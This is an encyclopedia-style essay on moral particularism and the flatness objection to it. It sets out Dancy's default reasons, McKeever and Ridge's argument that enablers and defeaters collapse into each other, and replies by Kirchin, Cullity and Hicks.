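# Moral particularism and the flatness objection: why some features of actions seem central and others peripheral

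## Reasons, principles and context

Moral particularism is the view that moral judgement and moral truth do not depend on true moral principles. The opposite view, moral generalism, is that we understand morality best in terms of such principles. Most of the famous moral theories are generalist. Immanuel Kant sought a single supreme principle of morality, and the utilitarians offered a different one, that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness. In 1930, W. D. Ross instead listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, with no rule for settling conflicts between them. Particularists doubt even this list. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop particularism, in papers from the early 1980s on and in two books, *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004).

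Causing pain and breaking promises seem to matter morally in their own right, while the colour of someone's shoelaces does not. This difference is hard to explain if context decides what matters and if, as several particularists have held, any feature could matter in some context. This is the flatness (or flattening) objection, a persistent complaint against particularism. Both sides argue about it using the terms reason, valence, enabler and defeater, and much of their disagreement depends on how those terms work.

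### Reasons and how they fail

In this debate, a moral reason is a fact that counts morally for or against doing something. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen (2018) distinguishes this justifying sense of "reason" from an explanatory one, in which a driver's drunkenness is the reason why the car crashed but does not justify the crash. The fact that a policy would make the poorest people even worse off is a reason against the policy in the justifying sense.

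*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes the picture of reasons that most parties take for granted. For example, Andy chooses between two apartments by listing the pros and cons of each, deciding how heavily each item weighs, and seeing which apartment comes out ahead. Applied to morality, the picture has three levels. At the bottom are plain facts about an action, such as that it would cause pain or break a promise. Some of these facts give reasons, and the reasons together settle whether the action is right or wrong overall. A feature's valence, a term particularists borrowed from chemistry, is whether it counts for an action, against it, or neither way. Valence is separate from weight, which is how much the feature counts.

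A feature that normally gives you a reason to act can fail to determine what you should do in two ways. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child and miss the lunch, but your promise still counts, so you owe your friend an explanation and perhaps an apology. Philosophers call a reason that counts but can be outweighed a pro tanto reason. Now suppose instead that your friend got the promise out of you with threats. Many people would say that this promise gives you no reason to turn up, and that you have nothing to apologise for if you stay at home. The threat is a defeater, a condition that stops a feature from being the reason it would otherwise be. You rightly miss lunch in both cases, so an observer cannot distinguish them by the verdict alone. Whether you owe your friend anything afterwards is a better guide.

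Other conditions let a feature be a reason in the first place. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two of Dancy's main generalist critics, grant particularists this point in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007). If you promised to meet me for lunch, your reason to come is that you promised, not that you promised and are able to come. Your ability to come matters, since nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do, but it does not count in favour of coming. You are able to go to many lunches that you have no reason to attend.

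Dancy calls a condition of this sort an enabler. Without it the other fact would not have favoured the action, but the enabler is not part of what favours the action. In an interview with Marshall, *ethics without principles*, he compares enablers to a theatre's backstage staff, who make it possible for the actors to perform but do not themselves act. He also gives the example of police finding the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think the butler guilty. It also matters that the gun does not look planted, but that is not additional evidence of guilt. Had it looked planted, its being in the cupboard would have pointed towards his innocence. Dancy recognises other roles that a fact can play. For example, the fact that nobody else is around to help may strengthen your reason to help someone in trouble, without being a separate reason.

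### Absolute and pro tanto principles

"Lying is wrong" can mean that every lie is wrong overall, whatever else can be said for it (an absolute principle), or only that lying always counts against an act (a pro tanto principle). The two readings take different evidence to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the case of a lie that saves a life. That lie may well be right. If it is, the absolute principle is false, but the pro tanto principle could still be true, because the good of saving the life can outweigh the badness of lying.

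Dancy has a general argument against a morality made up of absolute principles, which he gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Suppose that all actions of type A are wrong and all actions of type B are right. If a single action could be of both types, one of the two principles must be false. So where absolute principles supply all our reasons, there can never be a real conflict between reasons for and against the same act, only a mistake about which principles are true. Most people think such conflicts are real. A generalist can avoid the problem by settling for just one absolute principle, as utilitarians do, or by moving to pro tanto principles, which conflict all the time without any of them being false. Ross took that course. (He called his principles "prima facie duties", a label he came to regret, since it suggests duties that hold only at first sight.)

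Particularists also want to reject pro tanto principles, which is harder because a justified lie is not a sufficient counterexample. They need a lie that is in no way worse for being a lie.

### Holism and atomism

Particularists think there are such lies because they accept holism about reasons. According to holism, a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another action, or make no difference to it either way. Atomists hold the contrary view, that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason with the same valence wherever it occurs.

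Two kinds of example recur in the literature. The first involves pleasure. The fact that an action would give someone pleasure usually counts in its favour. But when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, in Berker's version, his pleasure does not improve the act, and many particularists think it makes the act worse. The second involves games. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and are free to break them, so deceiving other players is part of the game. The usual objection to lying seems not to arise there at all, rather than being outweighed by the enjoyment of the game. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, trace this type of case to Dancy's 1993 book, which mentions games in which lying is part of the fun. Tsu goes further in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, saying that in a bluffing game, the fact that something is a lie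 may become a reason to say it.

Atomists have answers to both. A utilitarian can insist that Tyler's pleasure does count in favour of what he does, but that the cat's pain far outweighs it. On this account, our revulsion is a judgement about Tyler's character that we mistake for a judgement about the act. As for games, an atomist might say that dishonesty is the feature that always counts against an act, and that a bluff among consenting players is not dishonest.

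A more general answer is that holists describe reasons incompletely. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, uses the example of a promise to mend a bicycle. On the atomist's account, my reason to mend it is that I made an informed and uncoerced promise to do something morally permissible, and so on, until the list includes everything that Dancy would call an enabler or the absence of a defeater. A reason as full as that may never change its valence. Critics of this move object that such large bundles of facts would seldom recur from one case to the next. They also doubt that anyone acts for a reason so described, since I think of my promise, not the whole list, when I set out to mend the bicycle. Väyrynen thinks more examples will not settle the matter, because the two sides already disagree about what the reason is in each example before they consider whether its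 valence can change. That seems right, and it means that holism depends on the distinction between reasons and enablers at least as much as on intuitions about cats and board games.

Dancy also argues from reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and not even a weak reason to believe it is red. Reasons for belief are therefore holistic, and it would be odd if moral reasons alone worked differently. Berker's course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), questions the premise. Many epistemologists would deny that facts about how things look are the basic reasons for belief here. The case may also not be typical, since it is much less clear what could reverse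 my reason for believing that one and two make three.

Holism claims only that the way a feature counts could change in some possible case, so a feature might still count the same way in every actual case. Dancy has conceded that a few reasons may not vary with context, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, therefore distinguishes weak holism, which permits some invariant reasons, from strong holism, which permits none.

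### What particularists and generalists disagree about

Philosophers have given moral principles two roles. Principles that explain what makes actions right or wrong are often called standards, and those that help people decide what to do are called guides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McKeever and Ridge illustrate the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is nearly useless as advice, whereas "hold a diversified portfolio" is good advice but does not explain what success is. Similarly, many utilitarians believe that their principle explains why acts are right, but recommend simpler rules for everyday decisions.

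One can be a particularist about standards and a generalist about guides, or the reverse. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (Hicks, 2014) sets out a minimal particularism, which denies that any true principles link descriptive features to moral ones but takes no position on how to deliberate. This view allows that people might do best to reason with principles that are strictly false. Other particularists do give practical advice, warning that someone who relies on principles will attend only to the features those principles mention and overlook what is unusual about the case. Generalists reply that a principle can be a reliable guide without being a rigid checklist, and they agree that applying one takes judgement. Chappell (2005), in a review of *Ethics without Principles*, argues that particularism has to be more than the advice to pay attention to particulars, since nobody rejects that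 advice.

Particularists' claims vary in strength even when they concern only standards. Some deny that there are any true moral principles, while others say only that we have no good evidence for any. Dancy's later position is that moral thought and judgement do not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. This position is the easiest to defend because it could still hold if a few true principles were discovered. The definition at the start of this section follows it.

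Many particularists also claim that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict. Berker argues that this claim, together with holism, leaves them without a coherent idea of a reason. He compares reasons to gravitational forces. If the pull of one particle on another could change or reverse whenever a third particle moved, and no formula gave the total force from the individual pulls, it would be hard to know what anyone meant by saying that one particle pulls on another. He thinks the same is true of saying that a fact "counts in favour" of an act when both its valence and its effect on the verdict vary without any pattern one could write down.

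### Why holism does not establish particularism

Holism rules out only principles that ignore context. For years particularists argued directly from holism to the stronger conclusion that, because features change their valence from case to case, there can be no true principles about what they contribute. One principle that takes context into account is that an act's giving someone pleasure counts in its favour, unless the pleasure is sadistic, in which case it does not count at all. Anyone who accepts this principle accepts that pleasure is a reason in some cases and no reason in others, as holists claim, yet the principle could hold without exception.

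McKeever and Ridge made this argument in 2005. They find the same structure in Kant, who on their reading took a person's happiness to count in favour of an act only when the happiness and the way of getting it were morally permissible. Dancy told Marshall that McKeever and Ridge had persuaded him that holism does not entail particularism, and that he had lost one of his favourite arguments.

One of his replies is that, given holism, it would be a "cosmic accident" if principles could capture how reasons behave. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a non-malicious pleasure, the corresponding principle would be no accident, and it would still allow for context.

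Dancy's other reply is to generalists who patch a principle after a counterexample, changing "all F actions are wrong" to "all actions that are F and not G are wrong". He objects that the patching might never end, and that the new principle treats the absence of G as one of the things that make the act wrong, when it may be only an enabler. The second objection seems answerable, because a generalist can include a condition in a principle without claiming that it is a reason. That leaves the question of whether the list of conditions ever ends. In Väyrynen's sample principle, a promise is always a reason to do what one promised, provided that it was informed and uncoerced, requires nothing impermissible, and has not been cancelled by the person who received it. The principle ends with a blank for any other relevant conditions. Berker, in his handout, finds it hard to think of more than three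 or four candidates for the conditions in any of Dancy's cases, which suggests that the blank may be short, but Hicks's minimal particularist holds that it is infinitely long.

The same worry applies to the features that can be reasons. McKeever and Ridge point out that if there were only a manageable number of them, the prospect of writing morality down would look much better. This helps to explain why particularists have been so reluctant to limit what can matter.

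## The objection that particularism puts pain and shoelace colour on a par

In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy wrote that the idea of a complete list of the properties that sometimes make a moral difference makes no sense, because there is "no limit to the number of properties which can on occasion be important". Margaret Little, another leading particularist, gave the best-known example of this idea in her 2000 essay "Moral Generalities Revisited". She wrote that "any feature may assume moral significance", and mentioned shoelace colour and the day of the week. She added that, given a rich enough story, a change from Tuesday to Wednesday can make all the difference.

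Both remarks go further than holism. A holist can believe that certain features are never reasons anywhere, but Dancy and Little rule out no feature. In *Defeasibility of Moral and Legal Norms*, Strahovnik (2018) lists the openness of the set of relevant features and the variability of valence as separate claims. The flatness objection arises mainly from the claim of openness.

### From Tuesdays to a flat landscape

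Little's essay appeared in *Moral Particularism*, a collection she edited with Brad Hooker, and some of the other contributors had doubts about claims like hers. In a footnote, Roger Crisp wrote that if particularism is true, we should be a little surprised that certain considerations dominate our moral thinking. An extreme particularist, he thought, cannot explain why causing serious harm seems to matter so often, while the fact that the harm happens on a Tuesday never matters. (So the same book contains opposite verdicts on Tuesdays.)

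David McNaughton and Piers Rawling made a related complaint there about thick concepts, such as cruelty and kindness, which both describe and evaluate an action. They allowed that particularists could treat such features as commonly more important than others, but thought this would misidentify why they are important, because in their view moral relevance is part of what makes these concepts what they are. *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument* (Kirchin 2003) treats their complaint and Crisp's as a single argument.

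The complaints do not always contrast the same features, though. In *Particularism and Default Valency*, Kirchin (2007) sorts features into three groups: colours and days of the week, which hardly ever matter; pleasure, danger and death, which often do; and thick features such as justice. Pain and pleasure are not thick concepts, and Kirchin reports that Crisp, McNaughton and Rawling all accept that non-moral features can change their valence. One critic may want to separate shoelaces from pain and another to separate pain from cruelty, and a reply that does one may not do the other.

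Particularists worried about this too. In a passage that McKeever and Ridge quote, Mark Lance and Little observed that unqualified holism seems to connect lying, killing and inflicting pain no more closely to wrongness than telling the truth, healing and giving pleasure, since on that view each can count for an act, against it, or neither way. Lance and Little thought that a morally wise person understands "a deep difference in moral status" between inflicting pain and shoelace colour, even if both could make an act worse in some circumstances. Hicks treats the comparison of pain with pleasure as a separate worry from that of pain with shoelaces. Pain and pleasure can both plainly matter, but unqualified holism seems to leave out that pain usually counts against an act and pleasure usually counts for it.

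McKeever and Ridge presented their version of the objection at a conference on particularism at the University of Kent in December 2004, and published it in their book *Principled Ethics* (2006) and again in their 2007 article. They warn that particularists are so generous about what can be a reason that they threaten to "flatten the normative landscape". They argue that even if shoelace colour could provide a reason in the right context, it would still differ importantly from pain, pleasure or promising. In the book they add that they do not believe shoelace colour can provide a reason.

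Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, credits the image of a flat landscape to McKeever and Ridge, while Strahovnik traces the worry behind it to several writers, starting with the essays that Crisp, McNaughton and Rawling, and David Bakhurst wrote for the 2000 collection. Both could be right, because the worry seems to be older than the image. Crisp, McNaughton and Rawling do not mention a landscape in the passages that later writers quote from them. McKeever and Ridge also say that particularists had already noticed the danger. Thomas (2007), in *Practical Reasoning and Normative Relevance*, notes that they quoted Lance and Little's statement of it approvingly in the 2004 version of their paper. The essay containing that statement was still unpublished at the time, and Lance and Little (2004), in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context*, list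 it as forthcoming.

Strahovnik has since turned the worry into a general test, the non-flatness requirement. In the 2016 wording that Tuck quotes, any moral theory must "somehow account for the fact" that some features of acts are more central to morality than others. Strahovnik thinks radical particularism fails this test. His examples of central features include causing pain, honesty, keeping promises, benevolence and the dignity of persons.

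The requirement applies to every moral theory, so generalists must meet it too. A utilitarian can reply that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves, and a follower of Ross can point to his list of duties. But neither reply explains why happiness, or promising, has this standing. Kirchin makes the same point about generalists who appeal to fixed valence. Asked why justice counts so often, they can only answer that it always counts in the same direction, which does not explain how it came to matter. He concludes that critics can fairly ask particularists only to show that their view of reasons is consistent with some features being central, not to explain from scratch why those features are the central ones. Both sides may therefore start from the fact that pain is special, though Kirchin still thinks the challenge to particularists is tough.

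### Direct and indirect relevance

Whether particularists fail the test depends on what they mean by saying that any feature can matter. On one reading, almost everyone accepts this claim.

Hicks explains the difference with an example of an assault. Pat attacks a stranger in the street because she believes, falsely but with some justification, that she is defending herself. She believes this partly because the stranger has a visible neo-Nazi tattoo. The pain she causes makes a moral difference, and many people would say it does so without first making some other difference. The tattoo makes a moral difference only through other things, such as the views it expresses and the fear it causes. On Hicks's account, a feature is directly relevant when it makes a moral difference in some way other than by affecting another feature that matters. The pain is therefore directly relevant, while the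 tattoo is only indirectly relevant.

People with different moral theories sort features differently. A utilitarian thinks breaking a promise matters only through its effects on happiness, whereas Ross thought promises matter in their own right. The distinction does not depend on who is right about promises.

Cases where shoelace colour is indirectly relevant are easy to find. If a child will be miserable all day unless her laces are red, a utilitarian parent has some reason to look for red ones. If you have promised to wear red laces, a Kantian can agree that their colour matters. McKeever and Ridge use cases like these to argue that Little must mean something stronger. If she meant only that shoelace colour can affect something else that matters, her opponents could agree, and the claim would not be distinctively particularist. McKeever and Ridge therefore take her and Dancy to mean that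 such features can be directly relevant, by which they mean that the features can be part of the content of a moral reason.

That explanation is not quite equivalent to Hicks's definition. Kirchin points out that my reason to give someone a present now can be that it is Tuesday, if her anniversary falls today. Tuesday is then part of the content of my reason, but it matters only because of the anniversary. Thomas understands direct relevance as the relevance a consideration appears to have at face value. The fact that an act would inflict pain immediately seems to count against it, while the colour of a shoelace seems too trivial to count at all. So "direct" might describe how a feature gets its importance, what someone would cite as a reason, or how obvious the importance is. Hicks's definition suits the objection best, because a utilitarian could agree that Tuesday is sometimes someone's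 reason for acting.

### The argument in eight steps

Hicks reconstructs McKeever and Ridge's objection as an argument with eight steps. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Particularists accept holism about reasons.
2. Particularists hold that there are no true moral principles, absolute or pro tanto.
3. So particularists are committed to the claim that every feature could be morally relevant in some context.
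4. Some generalists accept that claim as well.
5. If some generalists accept it, particularists must believe something stronger.
6. So particularists must believe that every feature could be directly relevant.
7. If they believe that, they treat reasons of different kinds as if they were of the same kind, and particularism is unacceptable.
8. So particularism is unacceptable.

Steps 1 and 2 describe what particularists believe. The particularists whom McKeever and Ridge have in view all accept holism, but they are less united in denying principles. Little thinks that a true moral principle would be "philosophically serendipitous", whereas Dancy's considered position is only that morality does not depend on principles. Hicks allows that McKeever and Ridge may have had this weaker position in mind, and thinks that if the objection applies to it, it also applies to the outright denial of principles.

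Step 3 follows only loosely from the earlier steps. McKeever and Ridge write only that holism and particularism together suggest an enormous range of possible reasons, and Hicks denies that such a range follows from them. The best evidence that particularists accept step 3 is that Dancy and Little said so. The step is also plausible in its own right. Hicks finds it hard to think of a feature that could not matter in a sufficiently unusual situation, even having brown hair, standing on one foot or Pluto's being a Kuiper belt object. A particularist who rejected step 3 would have to accept that some features never make a moral difference, which is itself a general truth about morality.

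A further problem with step 3 is that Hicks's version equates being morally relevant with being a possible moral reason. Particularists have grounds for distinguishing the two, since an enabler, in Dancy's sense, makes a moral difference without being a reason. When Little writes that a change from Tuesday to Wednesday can make all the difference, she could mean only that the day enables or defeats some other reason, not that it is a reason itself.

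Few people would dispute Step 4, which rests on cases like the child's red laces. Step 5 rests on McKeever and Ridge's assumption that Dancy did not mean his remark in a sense that a utilitarian or Kantian could accept. It would indeed be an odd remark to make in a book against principles if everyone already agreed with it. But Hicks rejects Step 5 too, arguing that people who disagree about principles may agree about other things.

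Even if step 5 is true, step 6 does not follow. Particularists could accept something stronger than step 3 without believing that every feature can be directly relevant. For example, they might hold that many more features can be directly relevant than utilitarians or Kantians recognise. To reach step 6, McKeever and Ridge have to rely again on what Dancy and Little wrote, since neither put any limit on what can matter.

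Step 7 depends on the intuition, which many particularists share, that pain and shoelace colour are deeply different. But two features could both be capable of direct relevance and still differ in another important way. Almost any object could kill someone in the right circumstances, but a gun is still importantly different from a cushion. Dancy, like Lance and Little, looks for such a difference between pain and shoelace colour. Thomas instead accepts that the landscape is flat and denies that this is an objection.

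### What the critics want explained

The critics make four separate demands for a difference between pain and shoelace colour, often in the same paragraph. An account that meets one may fail another, so how well it replies to step 7 depends on which difference the critics have in mind.

Crisp asks why harm matters so often. Kirchin divides this into two questions: why some features seem to count whenever they occur, and why they count in the same direction when they do. An extreme particularist can answer that some features just happen to have mattered more often than others. In his earlier paper, Kirchin calls this a statistical fluke and finds the explanation hard to accept. A less extreme answer is that nearly everyone minds being in pain and hardly anyone minds what colour other people's shoelaces are, so we should expect pain to come up more often in moral life. This would explain the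 frequency without giving pain any special status as a reason.

If an act would hurt someone, we normally understand why that counts against it without hearing anything more, but if someone tells us that an act is wrong because of the colour of a shoelace, we want to hear the rest of the story. Little concedes this when she says that the story has to be rich enough. The same contrast can arise within a single feature. McKeever and Ridge use Lance and Little's example of pain that is part of an athletic achievement, which may count in favour of an activity. Something has to explain why pain counts in favour there, whereas there is no obvious need to explain why pain counts against an act.

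This differs from how often a feature matters. The colour of a traffic light matters almost every time a driver comes to one, and in the same way each time, but only because of the rules of the road and the danger of ignoring them. Conversely, Kirchin suggests that pleasure might by its nature tend to count in an act's favour yet fail to do so in most types of possible case, because people can take pleasure in so many things. If he is right, how often a feature matters is at best a rough guide to whether it needs a special explanation.

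**Necessity.** A critic may also want the difference between pain and shoelace colour to hold in every possible world, however its inhabitants live. McNaughton and Rawling seem to want this for thick features. Kirchin attributes to them and Crisp the view that a feature like kindness counts in favour of an act in every possible world, and that anyone who denies this has misunderstood what kindness is. McKeever and Ridge are more cautious, and leave open whether the landscape is necessarily not flat or whether we should be confident only that our part of it is not.

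If the critic demands that pain count against every possible act that causes it, particularists cannot agree without giving up holism about pain, and the critic has assumed that they are wrong. A fairer demand is that pain must always have a special standing, even if it sometimes fails to count. This is compatible with holism, because a feature can keep its standing in a case where something defeats it. But it rules out any account on which pain is central only because of how human beings happen to live.

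For Lance and Little, a wise person understands that pain and shoelace colour differ deeply. If someone approached every situation with no idea whether pain or shoelaces would matter, most of us would think she had failed to understand something, even if she reached the right verdict each time. Tuck connects this with moral education, and quotes a 2004 passage in which Lance and Little worry that without any structure, moral understanding would consist of one-off insights. It would then be puzzling how anyone could learn morality or even discuss it.

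To meet this demand, particularists have to say what the wise person knows. If she knows only that pain has usually mattered, her knowledge is statistical. McKeever and Ridge contrast this kind of knowledge, which is about what happens to be the case, with knowing something about pain itself. The second kind sounds more like wisdom, but particularists would then also have to explain how she could acquire it. If pain had a special status that nobody could detect, that might satisfy the demand for necessity, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. But a person could be wise about the world she lives in without knowing what would matter in every possible world, so an account of wisdom might succeed even if the demand for necessity is too strong.

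## Dancy's reply that some reasons hold by default

Dancy replies to the flatness objection that features differ in whether they count as reasons by default, even if context can change what any of them does. In *Ethics Without Principles* he writes that some reasons, known as default reasons, "arrive switched on", though circumstances may switch them off. Others count only when a suitable context switches them on.

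McKeever and Ridge restate the metaphor in terms of enablers and defeaters. A default reason needs no enabler, so pain counts against an act unless a defeater stops it. A non-default reason, such as the colour of a shoelace, counts only if some other fact about the situation enables it.

The idea that some reasons hold by default is consistent with holism, which requires only that a feature's valence can change from case to case. One of Dancy's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a default reason can be switched off. Wiping a man's brow is considerate, and ordinarily that is a reason to do it. But if he is sweating because he is torturing someone, the considerateness of the act gives you no reason to do it.

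Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, quotes Dancy as holding that we need an explanation only when a default reason does not count in its usual way. Pain is a default reason but shoelace colour is not, so we need an explanation when shoelace colour does count as a reason. That fits the way most of us ask for the rest of the story when someone cites shoelace colour as a reason, but not when they cite pain.

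Dancy also uses default reasons against people who think that some features always count the same way. Suppose a critic says that causing unnecessary pain to unwilling innocents always counts against an act. As Michael Lacewing explains in his review of the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Dancy can agree that it has done so in every case so far and still treat it as a default reason that nothing has yet switched off. In *Ethics without reasons?*, however, Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. An animal cannot deserve punishment or take pride in finishing a hard race, so the usual examples in which pain stops counting do not apply.

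Dancy means his distinction to be about the features themselves, not about what usually happens. Kirchin explains why a particularist should want this. If pain had its default only because it has counted against most acts, its force in one case would depend on how it combined with other features in other cases, and it is hard to see how those cases could affect this one. Kirchin therefore treats a default as something that a feature carries with it. In his view, kindness has a more robust default than pleasure because it takes more to switch kindness off. Days of the week have no default, because a day's being Tuesday never gives anyone a reason on its own.

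The metaphor of a switch can mislead because it suggests a feature that would count even if it were the only one present. Dancy rejects that idea. No act could be kind and have no other features, and he compares measuring a feature's contribution this way to judging a footballer by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. A default reason should therefore be understood as one that needs no special help from its context, though it still needs a context.

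A feature can also be a default reason in one direction only. McKeever and Ridge point out that when pain counts in favour of an athletic activity, the achievement it is part of is an enabler. Pain seems to need no enabler to count against an act. So to call a feature a default reason, we must also say which way it counts. This lets Dancy answer the worry that holism connects pain no more closely to wrongness than it connects pleasure. Either can count for or against an act, but by default pain counts against it and pleasure in favour, and each needs an enabler to do the opposite.

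### Cullity's presumptive reasons

In his paper for the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity proposed a category much like Dancy's, the presumptive reason, which is a pro tanto reason unless something undermines it. His examples include the facts that you would enjoy doing something, that someone needs your help, that others are relying on you, that you promised, and that what you are about to say is a lie.

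Cullity is more willing than Dancy to say what undermines such reasons. Enjoyments, needs and promises are always directed at something, and that thing can be bad. You may enjoy someone's humiliation, need information to swindle people, or promise to do something evil. Cullity thinks the reason disappears in these cases because the enjoyment, need or promise goes against some other presumptive reason that a good person would recognise. He treats lying to a murderer at the door similarly. Respect for people's pursuit of their own ends gives us a reason not to deceive them, but the murderer's ends do not deserve respect, so we have no reason not to deceive him about them.

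Cullity also argues that these features are special because each is at the core of a virtue. Nobody counts as kind, for instance, without treating other people's needs as presumptive reasons to help them. Shoelace colour, which Cullity does not discuss, does not seem to be at the core of any virtue.

Unlike most particularists, Cullity accepts that some descriptive features have a fixed valence. He thinks that inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act and is always wrong. This holds even if the victim is an evil megalomaniac whom somebody has to harm to save the world, because you may harm him for that purpose but not for enjoyment. Cullity finds this example by taking a kind of case in which enjoyment fails to be a reason and writing the exception into the description. He uses the same method to get two more examples, stealing for enjoyment and annoying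 people for enjoyment. Since each fixed valence yields an exceptionless pro tanto principle, a particularist who denies that there are any such principles cannot accept all of this account.

### The enabler that every reason needs

McKeever and Ridge accept that there are enablers and defeaters, but argue that these leave no room for default reasons as Dancy defines them. They note that every reason needs at least one enabler, the ability to act. If a default reason is one that needs no enabler, there are no default reasons, and pain again has no more special status than shoelace colour.

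McKeever and Ridge themselves supply a small repair that can save the definition. They call the ability to act a global enabler, because without it nothing could be a reason for the act. The ability to refrain may be another, because reasons guide choices, and someone who cannot help doing a thing has no choice to guide. A local enabler matters only to a particular kind of reason. For example, being part of an athletic achievement can enable pain to count in favour of an activity. (Dancy prefers "generic" and "specific" to "global" and "local".) A default reason is then one that needs no local enabler. This seems to be what Dancy wanted, since the ability to act does not explain the difference between pain and shoelaces.

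The repaired definition still assumes that pain can count against an act without a local enabler, and Kirchin shows that one could doubt even this. One could say that a death is only a biological fact, which gives a reason only because of the further fact that deaths matter. Kirchin suggests calling such a further fact a bare enabler. He does not decide whether pleasure, danger and death need bare enablers, but he notices that pleasure may differ from Tuesdays even if they do. Once we add the bare fact that pleasure matters, an act's being pleasant seems to count in its favour, whereas adding the bare fact that Tuesdays matter still gives us no idea whether its being Tuesday counts for the act or against it.

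### The collapse argument

McKeever and Ridge's main objection applies to the repaired definition too. Suppose we agree that pleasure is a reason for an act, except when it is sadistic. We could say that pleasure is a reason unless it is sadistic, which makes sadism a defeater, so pleasure can be a default reason. Or we could say that pleasure is a reason provided that it is not sadistic, which makes the lack of sadism a local enabler, so pleasure is not a default reason. The two descriptions are equivalent in every possible case, and McKeever and Ridge think they are two ways of writing the same thing.

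McKeever and Ridge argue that a feature needs an enabler if and only if something can defeat it. If a feature needs an enabler, the absence of that enabler is a defeater. Dancy says this himself and regards it as trivial. Conversely, if something can defeat a feature, the feature needs an enabler, namely the absence of all its defeaters. McKeever and Ridge see no reason why Dancy should deny this, since he defines an enabler counterfactually, as something without which the feature would not have been a reason.

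They illustrate the argument with a toy theory on which exactly two things can stop pain from counting against an act:

- (a) the pain is part of some excellence, such as an athletic achievement;
- (b) the pain is part of a deserved punishment.

Let E be the fact that neither (a) nor (b) holds. If I kick a stranger in the street, E holds and his pain counts against what I did. In the last miles of a marathon, (a) holds, so E does not, and the runner's pain does not count against running. In a just punishment, (b) holds, so E does not, and the pain does not count against punishing. "Pain counts unless (a) or (b)" and "pain counts provided that E" must give the same result in every case, because E is the denial of "(a) or (b)".

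McKeever and Ridge add that E helps to explain why pain is a reason when it is one. Suppose someone assumes I was carrying out a deserved punishment, and so cannot see why the pain I caused counts against my act. If I tell her the pain was not deserved, she will understand. So E explains why the pain is a reason without being part of the reason, which is what particularists say enablers do.

E is also a local enabler, because it concerns pain in particular, so pain is not a default reason. Neither is any other feature that has even one defeater. Adding more defeaters to make the theory realistic would only make E longer. The only default reasons left are those that nothing could ever defeat. If Crisp is right about animals, their suffering would qualify, but pain in general would not. Dancy needed to distinguish pain from shoelace colour among the reasons that vary with context. His distinction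 now separates only reasons that vary from reasons that do not, and a holist thinks pain and shoelace colour both vary.

The redescription also works in the other direction. Suppose that shoelace colour counts against an act only in one strange kind of situation, S. We can then say that it counts against an act unless the situation is not S. Described this way, shoelace colour looks like a default reason with an extremely common defeater.

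### Whether an absent defeater explains as much as an enabler

The two halves of the argument show that a feature has defeaters if and only if it has enablers, at least if we count the absence of a defeater as an enabler. But two conditions can always occur together without explaining equally well. Given the sun's height, we can work out a flagpole's height and the length of its shadow from each other, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length.

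The contrast between a puck sliding across very smooth ice and a sledge on grass is a better parallel than the flagpole, because a pole and its shadow are separate things, whereas E is just the absence of (a) and (b). The puck keeps going unless something stops it, while the sledge moves only as long as somebody pulls it. "Nothing has stopped it" and "somebody is pulling it" can both be good answers to the question of why something is still moving, but only the pull keeps anything moving. Dancy could say that E is like the lack of an obstacle on the ice, since it leaves pain to count as it would anyway, whereas an enabler for shoelace colour is like the pull on the sledge.

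McKeever and Ridge count something as part of an explanation if it tracks what the outcome depends on, in a way that can clear up someone's puzzlement. "Nothing has stopped it" and E both pass this test, so they are right that E explains in this broad sense. Whether that makes E an enabler depends on whether enablers have to do more than this. The toy example does not settle that question, because it was built so that the two descriptions always apply together.

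Cullity argues for a narrower idea of explanation. Suppose that birds damage a vineyard, and that they would have done much less damage if the trees next to it had flowered before the grape harvest. The lack of flowers helps to explain the damage if the trees normally flower by then, but not if they never flower that early. Cullity concludes that even if something would not have happened in the presence of B, the absence of B need not be part of the explanation of why it happened. By the same reasoning, E need not be part of the explanation of why pain counts against kicking a stranger.

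This does block the step from "could have been defeated" to "needs an enabler", but it creates a serious problem for Dancy. The difference in the vineyard depends on what normally happens there. A default reason defended in this way would therefore depend on our background expectations, when Dancy wanted it to depend on the nature of pain. McKeever and Ridge themselves accept a version of default reasons that depends on what people in a conversation take for granted.

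Dancy replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. In *Defending the Right* (2007), he considers what might be his best response to several critics from the Kent conference, including McKeever and Ridge on default reasons. He speaks only for himself and says that his approach is certainly not the only possible one. A particularist can distinguish default reasons from others differently, as Lance and Little do by appealing to privileged conditions.

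Dancy's view that facts can fully explain why something is so without guaranteeing it might seem to help him here. Many philosophers assume the opposite, and Berker's handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, identifies Dancy's denial of that assumption as the crux of his case for particularism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy applies the same idea to promises. Adding conditions to "I promised", such as that the act is not immoral and that nobody forced the promise out of me, produces an elaborate guarantee that there is a reason somewhere on the list, rather than a fuller reason. Similarly, the pain could fully explain why there is a reason against an act, even though it would not have been a reason without E.

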